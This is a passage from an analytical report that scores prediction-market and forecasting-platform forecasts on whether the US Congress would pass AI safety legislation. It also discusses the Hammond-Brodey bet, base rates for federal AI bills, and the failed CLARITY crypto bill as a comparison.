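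Forecasts with later deadlines matter more for the next Congress, but the available ones are old and most have few participants. The 25% chance of mandatory safety checks by January 2029 drew the most forecasters, but it dates from a year before Democrats won both chambers. AdamK's Manifold market on a near-total moratorium before 2030 stood at 34% in December 2025, with five traders and Ṁ550 in volume. That is only four points below Neyman's market a few weeks earlier, although AdamK's rules are far stricter. AdamK's deadline is three years later, which could justify such a small gap, but with five or six traders in each market, the gap may be due to chance.

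Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* is close to useless as a forecast. It concerns a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The price was 50% in April 2026, but this did not reflect anyone's bet on whether Congress would override the law. The only trader had bought Ṁ20 of No because the description wrongly gave a deadline of 31 December 2026, and had sold the position after the market's creator admitted the error.

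## How accurate the resolved forecasts were

Congress passed none of the laws these questions covered, so the forecasters who gave the lowest odds scored best. Their scores are weaker evidence of skill than they may seem, because most of the questions depended on the same few decisions in Congress.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. When the outcome is no, the score is the probability squared. Metaculus forecasters gave a US or Californian licensing rule a 10% chance, which scores 0.01. Manifold traders put a copy of the question at 21%, which scores 0.044, though that reading is undated and may come from a different month. In Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, four traders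 put the chance of a safety law before 2026 at 34%, which scores 0.116.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between low forecasts unless the unlikely event happens. If a question resolves no, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 4% forecast scores 0.0016. If it resolves yes, they score 0.98 and 0.92.

A fair comparison also needs forecasts from a fixed date well before the deadline. The RAND crowd's final forecast was 1%, but by the end of December 2025 it was obvious that Congress had run out of time. The final figure alone does not show whether the crowd already expected this in the spring.

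Two forecasters' personal pages show how far the consensus had moved since each person's last forecast. In December, one person's page, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, showed that the consensus had dropped three points since 1 May, to 1%, so it must have been about 4% in May. The other person's page showed no change since 6 June. The crowd had therefore reached 1% almost seven months before the deadline, which is a much better result than being right only in the last week.

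Metaculus scores forecasts as they stood on a date it sets, called the spot scoring time. For the licensing question, that date was 19 May 2023, two days after the question opened. For the question on the 2025 moratorium, it was 4 July 2025, three days after the Senate had removed the provision, so the score mostly measures whether forecasters knew about the removal.

### The record

In the table, "inferred" means the saved copy of the question shows no result, so the outcome is deduced from what Congress did. A dash means no record of the price remains.

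| Question | Deadline | Early forecast | Score of early forecast | Last forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, US or California licence | End of 2025 | 14% (November 2024) | 0.0196 | 0.1% | No (inferred) |
| Metaculus, federal AI bill | End of 2025 | 5% (August 2025) | 0.0025 | 1% | No (inferred) |
| RAND, substantive regulation | End of 2025 | 4% (May 2025) | 0.0016 | 1% | No |
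| Kalshi, AI regulation | End of 2025 | 45% (May 2025) | 0.2025 | 1% | No (inferred) |
| Polymarket, AI safety bill | End of 2025 | – | – | 0.1% | No |
| Good Judgment Open, moratorium in the Senate | End of 2025 | – | – | 3% | No (inferred) |
| Manifold, moratorium (Austin) | 14 July 2025 | – | – | – | No |
| Manifold, AI development (Vollmer) | End of 2025 | 15% (July 2025) | 0.0225 | – | No |
| Manifold, large training runs (Barnett) | End of 2024 | – | – | – | No |
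| Manifold, major AI bill (Brodey) | 10 January 2025 | – | – | 3% (undated) | No (inferred) |

The inferences are fairly safe. The law firm Steptoe's tracker (2026), which covers selected topics, lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only law enacted as of January 2026, and the Cato Institute also says Congress failed to pass AI legislation in 2025. California's SB 53 does not affect the licensing question because it does not require a licence.

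None of the ten questions appears to have been voided. The table leaves out Bayesian's moratorium market on Manifold because its final resolution is unclear.

Two of the early readings come from lists of related questions shown beside other forecasts. The 14% for licensing appeared next to Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay*, and the 15% for Jonas Vollmer's market appeared next to Manifold's *Will the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025 become*. Vollmer's market, *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, had 35 traders and resolved no. Its rules required a law or executive order intended to make it illegal for frontier companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities. That was harder to satisfy than RAND's criteria, yet Manifold's price in July was about 15 times the RAND crowd's forecast in June.

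The five early forecasts have an average score of about 0.05. Kalshi's 45% accounts for four-fifths of the total, and without it the average is about 0.012. The 45% is an order-form price and may overstate what traders believed, although Kalshi's price chart had a scale up to 60%, which suggests the contract had traded at high prices at some point. RAND's crowd gave a similar question 4% in the same month, so part of Kalshi's bad score may come from doubt over whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act would count, rather than from misjudging Congress.

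The last prices are even less useful for judging accuracy. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* puts total trading in the Polymarket contract at $128,900, and the data site Struct counts 499 traders. In the final trades Struct lists, one person spent $918 on No for a profit of 92 cents. A Brier score at that point would be almost perfect, but only because the year was nearly over.

The average also depends on which markets we include. An older copy of Vollmer's page on Manifold lists another market, with a 70% chance that AI would "get regulated" between the 2024 election and the end of 2025. That forecast would score 0.49 if the market resolved no and 0.09 if it resolved yes. The title is so vague that the TAKE IT DOWN Act could have been enough for a yes.

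Metaculus' *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2022) asked only whether anyone in Congress would introduce a bill before 2024 to limit the use of large language models. It had 224 forecasters and a final forecast of 1%, and it resolved no.

### The Hammond-Brodey bet

In August 2023, Samuel Hammond bet Ezra Brodey that Congress would pass a major AI law before the end of 2024, with a few extra days for the president to sign it. Hammond gave his reasons in *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

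Hammond mainly argued that Congress does little for long periods and then acts quickly in a crisis. It drafted and passed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act within two weeks of the World Health Organization declaring Covid a pandemic. Hammond expected a comparable shock from AI within 12 to 18 months, as more capable models, deepfakes, scams and cyberattacks convinced lawmakers that human-level AI was close.

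Hammond also answered objections in the post. Congress still had to finish a defence bill and an aviation bill, but the pandemic had also displaced a full agenda. 2024 was an election year, but so was 2020, one of the most productive years for legislation in modern history. He thought Democrats would hurry because they were likely to lose the Senate. AI companies were asking for regulation, and Congress could add AI provisions to the annual defence bill, as it had in the bill for 2021 with a law setting up a national AI initiative.

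The terms were generous to Hammond. Brodey opened a Manifold market, *Will the U.S. Congress pass, by January 10, 2025, a major bill*, with the same deadline and apparently the same definition of "major AI regulation". It lists 20 kinds of provision in seven areas, any one of which would have been enough, and Hammond pointed out that the law did not have to be good. The provisions include a duty for chatbots to reveal that they are AI, a ban on voice cloning, disclosure of the computing power used in training, and even guidelines for testing AI in fields where human safety is at risk.

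The stakes were much less generous. Hammond stood to win $400 or lose $800, so the bet broke even only if a law had a two-in-three chance of passing. Yet Hammond began the post by conceding that the probability "may not be high in absolute terms". At a 40% chance, Hammond's expected loss would have been $320. Either Hammond's private estimate was much higher than the post suggests, or making the argument in public was worth the money. We can infer little from Brodey's acceptance, since anyone who put the chance below two-thirds should have accepted.

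Congress passed no such law. On 23 December 2024, Time's *Congress may finally take on AI in 2025. Here’s what to expect* said that lawmakers had introduced dozens of AI bills that year but that lawmaking had moved much more slowly than the technology. Hammond owed Brodey $800 under the terms of the bet. A forecast of two-thirds would score 0.44, which is worse than a forecast of 50% would score.

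Hammond correctly predicted that Democrats would lose the Senate, but the loss did not produce a rush to legislate. The shock he predicted did not happen, and without it the usual reasons for expecting Congress not to act were enough. The argument that a crisis could make Congress act quickly is still untested, so the lost bet is better evidence against Hammond's timing than against that argument.

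### What a run of no outcomes can show

All ten questions in the table resolved no, so a forecaster who said 0% every time would have a perfect score of 0. The same forecaster would score 1 on any question that resolved yes. Someone who always says 15% scores 0.0225 on each no and 0.7225 on each yes, and does better in the long run if more than 7.5% of questions, or about one in 13, resolve yes. Ten questions are too few to show whether questions about AI laws resolve yes more often than that.

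If each question had a 15% chance of resolving yes and the outcomes were independent, all ten would have resolved no about 20% of the time. But the outcomes were far from independent, because eight questions had deadlines in July or December 2025 and the other two ended with the previous Congress or just before it. If we instead treat the record as two trials, one for each Congress, both would resolve no 72% of the time. The record is therefore good evidence against the view that a law was likely, including Hammond's odds, but it barely distinguishes a forecast of 15% from one of 2%.

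The platforms' general records cover far more questions. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. An error of that size is small for a market at 50%, but for a market at 4% it could mean a true chance anywhere from zero to 8%. The average also covers every market on the site, including busy ones on sport and elections, so it gives little reason to trust a price set by four people.

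Metaculus's crowd forecasts well, but some forecasters do better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared forecasts on 464 Metaculus questions. Leading AI models scored nominally slightly better than the crowd, and a group of expert forecasters clearly beat the models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a similar gap in 2026, with Metaculus's professional forecasters well ahead of models that were approaching the community prediction's accuracy. A few skilled forecasters who disagree with the crowd about an AI law therefore deserve some attention, although neither comparison is specific to legislation.

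### The base rate for AI bills

Another check is what happened to past AI bills. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin collected 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025. Three passed, none of them on AI safety, and one was voted down. Another 89 stalled in committee.

The study reports that Congress passed or rejected 4.23% of AI bills, compared with 6.25% of all bills. The AI figure doesn't match the study's own counts, since four out of 150 bills is 2.7%, and its categories add up to only 146 bills. By the same counts, 2% of AI bills passed. The study also found that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. This surprising result could easily be chance, because only four bills reached an outcome and the model included a dozen factors.

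The 2% figure is the chance that a single bill becomes law, but most forecasting questions are about whether any bill will. If 150 bills each had an independent 2% chance, it would be about 95% likely that at least one became law. Narrow AI laws pass from time to time, so a question that a narrow law would satisfy should get much higher odds than one that requires a law imposing general duties.

The Congress is the better unit for a comprehensive law. None of the four full Congresses between January 2017 and January 2025 passed one. Laplace's rule of succession, which is common for short records, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving a 17% chance per Congress. That estimate is only a rough starting point, because it is probably too high for the earlier Congresses, which paid AI little attention, and doesn't account for who holds power now. Still, four failures in a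 row are compatible with forecasts well above 2%.

### A crypto bill that traders expected to pass

The AI markets mostly began with low odds, so they can't show what happens when traders are confident that a bill will pass. By contrast, in February 2026 prediction markets gave the CLARITY Act, a bill to set federal rules for cryptocurrency markets, an 82% chance of becoming law that year, according to CryptoDesk's *CLARITY Act Odds Collapse to 13% Ahead of the Sept 15 Vote* (2026). By 1 September the figure had fallen to 13%.

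Kalshi traders still saw a 91% chance of a Senate vote before October. CryptoDesk presented this as a paradox, but the Senate can vote on a bill and block it. It did so on 15 September, when a procedural vote failed to advance the bill (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026). By 10 October, Polymarket's odds of passage were down to 5% (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%*, 2026). The bill still had not passed on 14 November, when Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) considered its chances in the weeks left.

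If the bill does not become law by the end of December, the February forecast will score 0.67, more than twice the combined score of all five early AI forecasts in the table. Traders' reluctance to lock up money would be a poor explanation for an error that large, because a trader who thought the bill had an even chance in February could have bought No for 18 cents and expected 50 cents back on average within the year.

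Even so, one failure does not prove that markets are too optimistic about legislation. Bills priced at 82% should fail almost one time in five, and this one drew attention partly because its odds collapsed. Testing for bias would require collecting every bill that markets once priced near 80% and counting how many became law. The case does show that much can go wrong between broad confidence in a bill and the Senate vote needed to advance it, and an AI bill whose odds rise that high next year would still need to pass that vote.
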